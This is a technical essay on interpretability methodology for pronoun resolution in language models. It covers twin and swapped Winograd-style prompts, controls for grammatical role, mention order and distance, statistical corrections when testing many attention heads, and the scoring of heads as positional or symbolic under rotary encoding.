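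Since the right name changes with every switch, a system's answer should change too. The consistency score is the percentage of answers that do. A system can be equally accurate on both versions and still have low consistency. The smallest version of GPT-2 scored 54.2% on both the original and the switched sentences, but its consistency was only 26.7%, meaning it chose the same name before and after the switch in nearly three-quarters of cases. These figures imply that it got both versions right for 23 of the 131 sentences, compared with about 33 for random guessing. A GPT-2 model more than six times larger got both right for 41.

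These results depend on how the researchers obtained an answer. They put each name in place of the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the two resulting sentences. A name that the model generally assigns a higher probability can then score higher both times. When they scored only the words after the inserted name, the smallest model's consistency rose to 48.9%.

In *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus*, Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018) applied the same test to 1,269 passages from Wikipedia and film subtitles, each with two names of the same gender. A rule-based coreference system scored 0% on consistency. It relied on a dictionary of how masculine or feminine each word is, so it chose the same name wherever that name stood. In the formula for L, this behavior corresponds to *b* alone. Six other systems and versions scored between 62% and 78%, and a BERT model trained on the corpus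 scored 69%. When the researchers added a copy of every training sentence with the names switched, BERT's consistency rose to 89% and its accuracy rose from 61% to 71%.

However, consistency does not detect a preference for the nearest noun. Swapping the girl and the boy moves the right answer to a new place, because "she" still means the girl. In the Emma and Janie sentence, "she" means whoever had the ball, so after a switch the right answer is the other name, in the same place as before. A rule that always picks the nearer name changes its answer after every such switch and scores 100% on consistency, even though it is wrong about Emma and Janie both times. BERT may do something similar after the extra training. If it changed 89% of its answers and only 71% of its original answers were right, then it changed its answer and was wrong both times for at least 18% of the passages. A preference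 for one place or one grammatical role would produce such errors, but so would misreading the situation.

We can therefore detect a fixed preference for a position in the sentence by comparing twins, and for a name by switching the candidates. Some sentences allow both changes. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Bob collapsed on the sidewalk. Soon he saw Carl coming to help", followed by a sentence in which "he" is either "very ill" or "very concerned". The person who collapsed is ill, and the helper is concerned. Combining the two name orders with the two adjectives again gives four prompts.

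The formula for L still works if it compares Bob with Carl, with *o* = +1 when Bob is the nearer name and *r* = +1 when Bob is the antecedent. The helper's name is always the nearer one, so *o* × *r* is +1 whenever the adjective is "concerned". If a head merely associates the word "concerned" with the name Bob, that association therefore appears in the interaction term, *i*, and not in *s*. A positive *s* requires the head's attention to depend on who collapsed and who came to help, although a simple association between "collapsed" and "ill" could produce that dependence. In a GPT-style model, the researcher has to read the attention from the adjective or a later token.

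### Scoring twins together

A system that ignores the deciding word gives the same answer for both twins, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%. A stricter score gives credit only when both are right, which lowers that system's score to zero. With two choices per sentence, it also lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) calls this measure pair accuracy. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) generalises it to groups of any size by giving each group the score of its worst member.

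Elazar and colleagues found large differences between scores on single sentences and scores on pairs. After extra training on WinoGrande, a large crowdsourced set of similar sentences, the BERT-type model RoBERTa-large scored 89.7% on single Winograd sentences and 79.4% on pairs. They also tested models without such training by replacing the pronoun with the right noun and asking which of the two deciding words fits, as in "the trophy is too ___". BERT-base scored 56.5% on single sentences, slightly better than guessing, but only 15.2% on pairs, so it must have chosen the same word for both twins in about 83% of pairs. The largest model in ALBERT, a family of compact BERT variants, scored 78.8% on single sentences and 57.6% on pairs.

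A good pair score does not prove that a model understood the sentence. When the researchers deleted both nouns, leaving nonsense such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the trained RoBERTa still got 40.4% of pairs right. They suspect the model had memorised the trophy example, which is common online.

*WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of sentences about occupations that can be scored in pairs. It has 360 sentence templates, each with four sets of pronouns, for 1,440 sentences. In one pair, the counselor informs the patient that "his" qualifications were in psychology, or that "his" insurance covered the sessions. The two sentences are identical up to and including the pronoun. Disambiguation consistency is the percentage of such pairs in which a system gets both sentences right. Pronoun consistency is the percentage of templates that a system gets right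 with all four of "he", "she", "they" and the newer pronoun "xe". Random guessing would score 6.25% on pronoun consistency.

SpanBERT-base, a BERT-type model trained for coreference, got 24.3% of pairs right, about the same as guessing, although it scored well above chance on single sentences. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it tends to link a pronoun to a particular antecedent regardless of the rest of the sentence. FLAN-T5-xl, a model trained to follow instructions, scored highest, at 51.4%. This is surprisingly low given that its accuracy on single sentences was between 82% and 94%, depending on the pronoun's grammatical case. An average of 88% would guarantee that at least 76% of pairs were entirely right, so the consistency score must have required more than two correct answers per pair, perhaps success with several wordings of the question.

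For a single attention head, pair scoring has the same weakness as accuracy. Head A from the invented example gets no pair of pronouns entirely right, and neither would a head whose attention didn't depend on the pronoun. Pair scores can identify a head or model that doesn't reliably use the cue, but finding out what it does use requires measuring the preference itself.

Abdou and colleagues measured this in the output of BERT-large. They hid the deciding word, which makes the twins identical and leaves no good basis for choosing either noun. On the switchable sentences, BERT preferred the second noun in 66.9% of cases, and in 70.4% after the nouns were swapped. The preference survived the swap, so it was for the position rather than the particular nouns. Restoring the deciding word often had little effect. The probability BERT gave a noun when it was the right answer correlated strongly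 (about 0.75) with the probability it gave the same noun when it was the wrong answer. In one pair, Alice looks for a friend in a crowd and spots her quickly because "she" either has good luck or wears a red turban. BERT strongly preferred Alice in both versions.

BERT's preference for the second noun disappeared when the researchers rewrote the sentences in the passive. It then preferred the second noun in only 38.1% of cases, and in 39.8% with the nouns swapped. A model that simply favoured the nearer noun would have kept preferring the second one. The researchers suggest that BERT prefers nouns in the object role, which usually come second in active sentences.

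## Controls that make a swapped pair a fair test

When Abdou and colleagues rewrote Winograd sentences in the passive, BERT stopped preferring the second noun. Without the passives, that preference would have looked like recency. An order swap alone can mislead in the same way, because exchanging two nouns changes their distance from the pronoun but can also change who did what, which noun is the subject and how plausible the sentence is. Researchers can control most of these confounds by adding another version of the prompt or choosing the words more carefully. Other confounds come from how researchers read and count attention.

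### Role, order of mention and distance

In "The girl praised the boy. She smiled", "girl" is the subject, the first mention and the noun further from the pronoun. Swapping the two nouns makes it the object, the second mention and the nearer noun. If a head's attention weight on "girl" then rises, any of these changes could explain it. The controls in this table change fewer things at once.

| Change | Before | After | What stays the same |
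|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The girl praised the boy. She smiled. | The boy was praised by the girl. She smiled. | Who praises whom |
| Exchanged sentences | The girl sat down. The boy stood up. She smiled. | The boy stood up. The girl sat down. She smiled. | Both nouns are subjects |
| Filler | The girl praised the boy. She smiled. | The girl praised the boy. It was raining again. She smiled. | Roles and order of mention |

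The passive moves the girl closer to the pronoun and keeps her as the one who praises, but it makes the boy the grammatical subject, so the subject still comes first. Separating the subject from the first mention requires a rarer construction, such as "It was the boy that the girl praised", where the boy comes first but the girl is the subject of "praised".

Some passives don't reorder the candidates. Abdou and colleagues turned "Sid explained his theory to Mark" into "The theory was explained by Sid to Mark", and Sid still comes before Mark. Passives are also harder for people, whose accuracy was 97.9% on the original sentences and 92.3% on the passives. A model may therefore do worse on passives for reasons other than noun order.

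Exchanging whole sentences keeps both nouns in the subject role, but the later noun is still both the second mention and the nearer one. Adding filler either after both nouns or between them can separate the effects of mention order and distance. Suppose a head's weights are inversely proportional to distance, and the two nouns are 4 and 12 tokens before the pronoun. The nearer noun gets three times the weight of the other. Eight tokens of filler after both nouns put them 12 and 20 tokens back, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. The same filler between the nouns puts them 4 and 20 tokens back, and the ratio rises to 5. If a head gives more weight to the last noun mentioned regardless of distance, neither filler should change the ratio much.

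*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) uses filler words between a noun and its modifier to study how models settle the meaning of ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb" the lamb is meat, and in "friendly lamb" it is an animal. In Pythia-14M, a very small decoder, head 3-2 (layer 3, head 2) put an average of 0.76 of its attention from the ambiguous noun on the word that decides its meaning. Head 3-1 also looked like a good candidate for linking the two words. With the phrase "friendly sort of lamb", head 3-1 still attended to "friendly", but head 3-2 attended mainly to "of", which showed that it had mostly been following the previous token.

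Filler should not introduce new candidate antecedents. Abdou and colleagues inserted a clause after the first noun in each sentence. In one example, the clause mentions that Sid had appeared on a panel with Chris, who becomes a third possible antecedent. Their results are still informative about distance. The clause moved the first noun further from the pronoun, but with the deciding words hidden, BERT's preference for the second noun fell slightly, from 66.9% of sentences to 63.6%. This fits a preference for a grammatical role better than one for the nearer noun.

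### Object preferences that look like recency

Two studies of implicit causality show how hard it is to identify the source of such a preference. Implicit causality is the tendency of a verb to suggest which person caused an event. After "Lavender frightened Kate because she", readers usually take "she" to be Lavender. If the verb is "admired" instead, they usually take "she" to be Kate.

In *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, Davis and van Schijndel (2021) gave models sentences such as "the man admired the woman because ___ was there" and recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. They averaged the probabilities over 14 pairs of nouns, with every noun in both positions, so a general preference for "man" or "he" should cancel out.

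| Model and type of verb | Pronoun for the object | Pronoun for the subject |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, verbs that favour the object | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| BERT, verbs that favour the subject | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, verbs that favour the object | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa, verbs that favour the subject | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The verb affected both models in the expected direction, but BERT preferred the object even after verbs that lead readers to choose the subject. Davis and van Schijndel say this overall preference is consistent with a recency bias. It is equally consistent with a preference for objects or for second mentions. Balancing the nouns cannot separate these explanations, because the object is the second and nearer noun in every sentence.

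Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, tested 305 verbs with prompts such as "John praised Mary because ___ was a dax". Because "dax" is an invented word, the ending doesn't favour either person. BERT and GPT-2 medium preferred the object for almost every verb, while human preferences were evenly split between subject-favouring and object-favouring verbs. The researchers acknowledge that grammatical role, order or proximity could explain the models' preference, and that role and order are hard to separate in English.

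To test proximity, the researchers swapped the clauses, giving "Because ___ was a dax, John praised Mary", which puts the subject closer to the blank. All four bidirectional models they tested became more balanced. The two versions of ELECTRA, a BERT-type model trained to spot replaced words, closely matched human preferences, but RoBERTa-large and especially BERT still strongly favoured the object. They conclude that proximity is one factor but not the only one.

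That conclusion is plausible, but the exchange also moved the pronoun before both names. A pronoun in an opening clause may tend to refer to the upcoming subject for reasons unrelated to distance. A cleaner test would keep both names before the blank, as in "Mary was praised by John because ___ was a dax". Here John is nearer to the blank and still does the praising. This version would also work for decoders, which cannot attend from an opening pronoun to later names.

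Kementchedjhieva and colleagues also subtracted each model's average preference for the subject or object, along with any preference linked to gender or the invented word. This raised the correlation between GPT-2 medium's preferences and people's from 0.22 to 0.38. Subtracting a general bias can make sensitivity to the verb easier to see, although it does not explain where the bias came from. The later study *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found that ChatGPT and Vicuna both chose the object more often after "Gary feared Anna because" than after "Gary scared Anna because". This comparison swaps the cue but keeps the names in the same order, so it measures the effect of the verb but not of recency.

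The same overlap can mislead researchers who study individual heads. An informal analysis of GPT-2 small, posted on a forum in 2026, reports that a head labelled L7H3 attends from the last token to the grammatical subject. It shows three prompts:

- "Alice gave Bob the book because", where the head attends to Alice.
- "Bob helped Alice move because", where it attends to Bob.
- "When Alice told Bob the news,", where it attends to Alice.

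According to the analysis, the head tracks the subject rather than attending to the first or last name. The prompts are evidence against attention to the last name and against a fixed preference for Alice or Bob. But the subject is the first name in all three prompts, so a head that always attends to the first name would produce the same pattern. The prompt "It was Alice that Bob helped because" would distinguish these two explanations, since Alice is the first name and Bob is the subject of "helped".

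### Choosing the nouns and verbs

Even when role and order are controlled, word choice can make one answer easier than the other. The table shows the most common problems and a possible fix for each.

| Problem | Prompt with the problem | Repaired prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gives the answer | The girl thanked the boy because she was grateful. | The girl thanked the woman because she was grateful. |
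| Number gives the answer | The guards watched the thief because they were on duty. | The guards watched the thieves because they were on duty. |
| A stereotype favours one noun | The nurse phoned the plumber because she had a leak. | Anna phoned Laura because she had a leak. |
| One noun goes with the deciding word | The lions ate the zebras because they were predators. | The lions chased the tigers because they were hungry. |
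| One name is rare or long | Mary called Wilhelmina because she needed help. | Mary called Susan because she needed help. |
| The swap changes the event | The girl scolded the boy. She smiled. | The girl met the boy. She smiled. |

Agreement in gender or number is a problem only if the researcher wants to claim more than feature matching. Word association is harder to avoid, even for experts. Trichelair and colleagues judged that 13.5% of the Winograd sentences could be solved by association, such as the link between "building" and "famous". One version of GPT-2 resolved 91.9% of those sentences correctly, but only 65.7% of the others.

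With a symmetric verb such as "met", swapping the nouns does not change which person is the more plausible antecedent, because "The girl met the boy" and "The boy met the girl" describe the same event. Symmetric verbs suit tests in which gender decides the answer. When the event itself is the cue, the verb has to be asymmetric, and the right answer may change with the swap, as it does in the Emma and Janie sentence.

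Names avoid many of the associations that common nouns carry, but they have their own. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues therefore made 200 versions of each prompt by pairing ten male names with ten female names in both orders. To make sure the model treated the names as common for their gender, they chose ones it predicted after phrases such as "her name is".

Rare names also tend to split into more tokens. If a one-token name gets an attention weight of 0.2 and each token of a three-token name gets 0.1, the longer name gets more attention when the researcher sums its tokens (0.3) and less when they average them (0.1). Name length also affects distance. In "Mary met Wilhelmina. She smiled", the extra tokens in "Wilhelmina" put Mary further from the pronoun, but after the swap they no longer come between the two. The simplest solution is to use names with the same number of tokens and check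 the counts separately for each model.

### Measuring the bias between original and switched sentences

Oba and Sugawara (2026) measured how much such word preferences matter in *CxMP*, a set of about 43,000 items that test whether models understand the meaning of sentence patterns. One item begins "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" and compares the probability the model gives to "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna" with the probability it gives to the same sentence ending in "Nancy". A switched version exchanges the names, and another version tests who received the receipt.

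Oba and Sugawara measured the absolute difference in accuracy between original and switched sentences, averaged over sentence patterns, at several points in the training of two OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The difference was largest for common nouns, where switching can produce unusual sentences such as "The student taught the teacher English". It was small early in training, then rose, and fell towards the end. They interpret this as the models first guessing, then relying on shallow shortcuts, and finally becoming more accurate.

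A small difference does not rule out a bias. A model that always chose the first name would get the "provided" question right in both orders, making the difference zero, but would get every "received" question wrong. Oba and Sugawara also measured the gap between the two questions, which followed a similar pattern, most clearly for artificial names such as "Name B". They suggest that unfamiliar names lead the models to rely on nearby cues, although a preference for the first name would also produce a gap.

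Averaging can also hide preferences for particular names. If a model prefers Gianna, and she comes first in about half of the original sentences, the preference raises accuracy on some originals and lowers it on others, so the average difference can be close to zero. Preferences among common nouns are less likely to cancel out, because the originals usually put the typical doer first. This may partly explain why common nouns showed the largest bias. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the difference for each pair of sentences before averaging.

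Replacing the content words with invented ones removes most associations, but may also keep the model from processing the sentence normally. When Oba and Sugawara did this for four sentence patterns, Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance. If a head fails on invented words, it may depend on word associations, or the failure may come from this disruption.

### Changes that should make no difference

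A head's attention can shift after a swap just because the words are different. Researchers can measure such shifts by making changes that should not affect the answer. Abdou and colleagues replaced nouns with synonyms and names with other names of the same gender. BERT gave the same answer in 68.4% of cases, compared with 96.1% for people. An order swap that changed 30% of BERT's answers would therefore not be evidence that order matters, because harmless substitutions changed about as many.

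Cue swaps need a similar control. *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (2022) introduced sentence pairs that differ in one word, like Winograd twins, but have the same answer. One sentence says that Jordan wanted to appear nice to Jim, so someone ate some breath mints. If a head's attention shifts as much in these pairs as in real twins, it is responding to the change in wording rather than a change of referent.

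### Reading small attention weights

Many heads put little attention on either noun, so comparing raw weights can make a clear preference for one of them look negligible. L, the log ratio of the two weights, does not have this problem.

Italian usually omits subject pronouns. When Davis and van Schijndel tested an Italian BERT, it gave pronouns referring to the object an average probability of 0.21 after verbs that favour the object and 0.19 after verbs that favour the subject, which was not a significant difference. After extra training on sentences with the missing pronouns put back, the probabilities rose to 0.63 and 0.56, and the difference was significant. The researchers concluded that the extra training had revealed hidden knowledge of the verbs.

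The ratios suggest that this knowledge was already visible before the extra training. At that point, the object pronoun was on average about 2.3 times as probable as the subject pronoun after verbs that favour the object, and 1.7 times after the others. After the training, the ratios were 2.4 and 1.75, so the relative preference hardly changed, although the total probability of a pronoun rose a great deal. For attention heads, researchers should therefore compare L rather than the raw weights, and set a minimum combined weight on the two nouns before they look at the results.

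Another common control is to subtract a simpler attention pattern. Rivière and Trott measured how much each head attends to the previous token in general and subtracted this from its attention to the deciding word. Head 3-2 in Pythia-14M passed this test at the end of training, yet it was the head whose attention moved to "of" when they inserted filler. Statistical controls like this are useful, but they don't replace changing the prompt.

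### Testing many heads

Choosing heads on one half of the items and testing them on the other works only if all versions of an item stay in the same half. If the "she" version of a prompt is in one half and the "he" version in the other, the test items are not really new. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues followed this principle when they used a model's vectors to predict the bias people show for each verb. They fitted the prediction on a random half of the verbs, tested it on the rest and repeated this 100 times.

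If a researcher instead tests all 144 heads for significance, about seven will pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if none has a real preference. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00035. Davis and van Schijndel applied it to their 54 tests and required a p-value below 0.0009.

Testing 144 heads puts a lower limit on the number of independent noun pairs needed. With ten pairs, the probability that a head favours the antecedent in every pair by chance is 1 in 1,024, which is not low enough for 144 heads. Twelve pairs would be enough, at 1 in 4,096. Building 200 prompts from one noun pair does not help, because they are not independent tests.

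Rivière and Trott used a less strict method that limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. The standard version ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit equal to its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. With 144 heads, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is about 0.0035. The researcher finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and accepts that result along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

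Even a corrected result may be weak evidence of what a model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found apparent responses because they did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, in which some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive and a simple probe could predict the sentiment to some extent. Correction should remove the individual correlations, but other effects can be well above chance and still be no larger than in a random network.

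Even an untrained attention head can show an effect that looks significant. Its query and key matrices are random, but they are the same in every prompt. If "she" happens to match "girl" better than "he" does, the same preference will tend to appear in every prompt that uses those words, and over 200 such prompts it would look highly significant. Using many different nouns reduces this risk. Researchers can also run the whole search on networks with fresh random weights and record the best head in each. With 20 random networks, a trained head that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. This test also accounts for the number of heads searched, because it uses the best head from each random network.

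The paper calls beating random networks a low bar, and it is one for coreference, because a trained head could beat every random network just by matching "she" with "girl". A harder test is to compare the head with a partly trained version of the same model, or with a model in which only one layer is random.

### Attention before the deciding word

In a decoder, attention from the pronoun cannot depend on a later word that determines the referent, such as the last word of "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so [heavy/weak]".

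To prove this, take two prompts that share their first *t* tokens, with the pronoun at position *t*. Let $h_i^{(\ell)}$ be the vector for token *i* after layer $\ell$ in one prompt, and $g_i^{(\ell)}$ the corresponding vector in the other.

1. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on the token and its position. So $h_i^{(0)} = g_i^{(0)}$ for every $i \le t$.
2. Suppose the vectors are equal after layer $\ell$ for every $i \le t$. In the next layer, token *i* can attend only to tokens 1 to *i*, and the rest of the layer works on each token separately. Its new vector is therefore the same function of the same inputs:

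$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}\big) = F_\ell\big(g_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, g_i^{(\ell)}\big) = g_i^{(\ell+1)}$$

3. By induction, the vectors are equal at every layer. The pronoun's attention weights depend only on the vectors at positions 1 to *t*, so they are equal in every head.

L is therefore the same for both twins, and the measured effect of the cue is exactly zero, however good the model is at resolving pronouns. Unless its two weights are equal, each head gives more weight to the referent in one twin and to the wrong noun in the other. Copying activations from the pronoun or any earlier token into the other twin's run also changes nothing. A difference larger than rounding error probably comes from a setup error, such as padding that shifts the token positions.

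One solution is to read attention from a later token that both prompts share, such as the final full stop, although the model may not look up the referent there. The deciding word is a poor choice because "heavy" and "weak" produce different queries whatever the referent is. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tried adding an ending for the model to complete with the referent, such as "The one who was a dax was". The models mostly performed at chance on verbs with no strong bias, so the researchers abandoned this format.

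Putting the deciding word first is often easier. Prompts about implicit causality already do this, since "frightened" or "admired" comes before the pronoun. In Rivière and Trott's study, the deciding word came too late for ambiguous verbs, since "broke" comes before "the promise", which settles its meaning. They left the verbs out of their main analysis, keeping 504 of 672 sentence pairs. For a later test they used sentences such as "The promise was broken", where "promise" comes before the verb.

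### Checklist

- Include both noun orders and both cues for every item.
- Add a version that separates role from order, and one that changes distance with filler.
- Check that people still choose the intended answer after every change.
- Match the nouns for gender, number, frequency and token count, unless one of these is the cue.
- Measure how much attention shifts when the answer should stay the same.
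- In a decoder, read attention from a token that comes after the deciding word.
- Report L together with the combined weight on the two nouns.
- Choose heads on one set of nouns and test them on another, or correct for the number of heads.
- Run the same search on an untrained or partly trained model.

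## Scoring a head as position-driven or content-driven

L, the log ratio of the weights on two nouns, requires choosing the nouns in advance. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, developed a test that applies to any earlier part of a prompt. They call a head positional if its attention stays on the same positions when their contents are swapped, and symbolic if its attention moves with the contents.

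### The two definitions

Before the softmax, a head computes a matching score for each earlier token. Let $z_{kj}$ be the score between the query token and the vector of token *k* if that vector were at position *j*. In the actual prompt, each vector is at its own position, so the head uses only $z_{11}$, $z_{22}$ and so on, while the other values are the scores the vectors would get if they were rearranged.

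A head is positional on a prompt if

$$z_{kj} = z_{jj} \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } j,$$

which means that position *j* gets the same score whichever vector stands there. A head is symbolic on a prompt if

$$z_{kj} = z_{kk} \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } j,$$

which means that the vector of token *k* gets the same score wherever it stands. The query token keeps its own vector and position throughout.

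In "The girl stood by the boy. She smiled", "girl" is the second token and "boy" the sixth. With invented scores, the two kinds of head look like this:

| Vector | Positional head, position 2 | Positional head, position 6 | Symbolic head, position 2 | Symbolic head, position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| girl | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| boy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both labels describe a head on a particular prompt. For example, if every earlier token had the same key vector, any rotary head would be position-driven, because only position could affect its scores.

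### Why a focused head cannot be both

If a head is both positional and symbolic on a prompt, then $z_{jj} = z_{kj} = z_{kk}$ for any two positions, so every earlier token gets the same score. The exclusion theorem extends this to heads that only come close to both definitions. For positions *j* and *k* drawn independently at random,

$$\operatorname{Var}(z_{jj}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(z_{kj} - z_{jj})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(z_{kj} - z_{kk})^2\big].$$

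The first term on the right measures how far the head is from being positional, and the second how far it is from being symbolic. The proof has three steps:

1. The variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, so $\operatorname{Var}(z_{jj}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(z_{jj} - z_{kk})^2]$.
2. That difference splits into two parts, $(z_{jj} - z_{kj}) + (z_{kj} - z_{kk})$.
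3. Since $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$, the bound follows.

Suppose there are only two earlier tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. The variance is 1, so the two terms must add up to at least 1. If a head gave both tokens a score of 1 after they changed places, each term would be 0.5 and the sum would be exactly 1. If both terms are near zero, the scores must be nearly equal, and the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. The theorem leaves out the query token's score for itself, so such a head could still put most of its attention on the query token.

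### Scoring a swap

Heads in trained models rarely meet either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues also devised a graded score. They divide the prompt into blocks, such as sentences, and average the head's attention weights within each block. Then they exchange blocks *i* and *j* and measure again. Let *v* be the pair of averages before the swap, *v′* the pair at the same two places afterwards, and *ṽ* the pair *v* in reverse order. For one swap,

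$$s_{\text{pos}} = \cos(v', v) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \cos(v', \tilde v).$$

Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.1) before the swap and (0.1, 0.6) after it. They have moved exactly with the contents, so the symbolic score is 1. The positional score is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.6^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.12}{0.37} \approx 0.32.$$

A perfectly symbolic head has a positional score above 0, because attention weights cannot be negative and two pairs of positive numbers always point partly in the same direction. If the head's weights have the ratio *r* to 1, its positional score is 2*r*/(*r*² + 1), which is 0.8 when *r* is 2. A positional score of 0.8 therefore means little without the symbolic score and the weights.

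A head can also score high on both measures without attending uniformly. If its attention weights change from (0.6, 0.1) to (0.35, 0.35), both scores are 0.81, although the head had a clear preference before the swap. Both scores can exceed 0.95 only if the ratio of the two weights before the swap was below about 2 to 1.

A head's overall score is an average over many swaps, where swaps between blocks with very different weights count for more. Like L, it doesn't distinguish a mostly idle head from an active one. The positional score also doesn't show which position a head prefers. A head that always favours the first noun and one that always favours the nearest both score 1, whereas the position effect *p* in the decomposition of L would have opposite signs for the two.

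### Name-colour pairs in Gemma

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers of eight heads each. Each prompt contained 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour and the start of the answer. They read attention from the last token, just before the model names the colour. They chose nine evenly spaced sentences, asked about each in turn, and swapped pairs of them.

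Heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic. When the question was about the first sentence, symbolic behaviour predominated in Gemma, two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models. In Gemma, the balance gradually reversed as the sentence being asked about moved towards the end of the prompt, so a report that calls a head symbolic also needs to give the location of the answer.

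Across Gemma's heads, the two scores were negatively correlated, which the researchers take as strong support for the exclusion theorem. Part of that correlation comes from how the scores work. When the original weights are unequal and the new pair lies between *v* and its reverse, moving closer to one means moving away from the other. The averages also combine all the words in a sentence, so a high weight on Alice's sentence could come from attention to "Alice" or to "Red".

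### How rotary encoding supports both

Rotary encoding divides each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. Let pair *t* turn by an angle $\theta_t$ per token, and let $\varphi_t$ be the angle between the query's pair and the key's pair before rotation. At a distance of Δ tokens, the score is

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_t \lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_t\rVert \cos(\theta_t \Delta + \varphi_t).$$

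The lengths and $\varphi_t$ come from the vectors, so for fixed vectors only $\theta_t\Delta$ changes with distance. In Gemma, the speeds range from one radian per token to about 0.0001. Over 1,500 tokens, the slowest pair turns only about nine degrees, so its contribution depends almost entirely on content. A pair that makes half a turn over the prompt can go from raising a token's score to lowering it as the distance grows.

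Urrutia and colleagues scored each frequency of each head separately. Slow frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, as Barbero and colleagues had seen in particular heads of Gemma 7B. The fastest frequencies scored high on both measures and gave nearly uniform attention. Block averaging may contribute to this, because the fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens, roughly the length of one name-colour sentence. Its ups and downs would therefore largely cancel within each block.

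A head can pick out a position if its keys all point in the same direction, whatever the words are, and its query starts at an angle that rotation aligns with the key at the chosen position only. Picking out a word requires keys that point in different directions for different words, and rotation slow enough not to mix them up. The researchers saw the positional arrangement in a Gemma head at one of its positional frequencies.

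The link in Gemma is a correlation, so the researchers also set the rotary frequency directly. They trained one-layer models with one head and a single frequency on sequences of 32 tokens plus a query. One task was to return the symbol at a given position, and the other was to return the number attached to a given symbol. Slow rotation suited the symbol lookup but prevented the models from learning the position lookup. Fast rotation had the opposite effect. When rotation was too slow for the position task, accuracy fell most for answers in the middle of the sequence.

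### Choosing the nearest match

A head that picks the nearest noun of the right gender needs information about both content and position. The four-step rule system that outscored head 5-4 in BERT works similarly. Urrutia and colleagues studied an equivalent task, in which a symbol appears at least twice and the model must return the number attached to its last occurrence. They proved that in a simple one-layer model neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can do this, but a head with two rotary speeds can. One speed is zero and matches the symbol. The other is slow and favours nearer tokens, but too slightly for a nearby mismatch to outscore a distant match.

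The label for such a head depends on which nouns a researcher exchanges. Suppose that after "she", the head gives a female noun a score of 4 and any other noun 0, then adds 1 for the nearer of two nouns, so that gender matters more than distance. "Girl" then scores higher than "boy" in both orders, by 4 to 1 when it is farther away and by 5 to 0 when it is nearer. Exchanging these nouns gives a symbolic score above 0.99 and a positional score of about 0.06. If the nouns are "girl" and "queen", the nearer one scores higher by 5 to 4 in both orders, and the same head gets a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.65.

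A test that swaps only nouns of different genders would miss a recency preference that appears only when both nouns fit the pronoun. Researchers need pairs in which both nouns fit, as well as pairs in which only one does.

### How the two kinds of head form in training

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, tracked both scores while training a 12-layer decoder with one head per layer on two artificial tasks with 17-token sequences. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to go back, the number there gives the next step, and so on until the path reaches a letter. In the letter task, each step leads to the earlier pair whose first letter matches the second letter of the current pair. Both tasks took one to four steps.

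At the start of training, every head scored high on both measures, as we would expect from the exclusion theorem when weights are random and attention is nearly uniform. By the time accuracy reached its maximum, each head scored high on one measure and low on the other. The number task produced positional heads that counted back and symbolic heads that passed the result to later layers. The letter task produced only symbolic heads.

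The model trained on the number task learned one-step problems first, then two-, three- and four-step problems as more positional heads formed. The model trained on the letter task learned all four lengths at nearly the same time, when the last necessary head formed in layer 11. This timing is consistent with accuracy depending on pure heads, but does not prove it on its own.

### Longer inputs

The researchers then lengthened the sequences with extra tokens that the model could ignore. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length. On the number task, accuracy dropped with almost any extra length.

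The geometry of rotation offers an explanation. A positional head with one rotary speed has to fit every position onto one circle. With *n* positions, some two of them lie within an angle of 2π/*n* of each other, so the gap between the best score and the runner-up can be no larger than

$$1 - \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) \le \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}.$$

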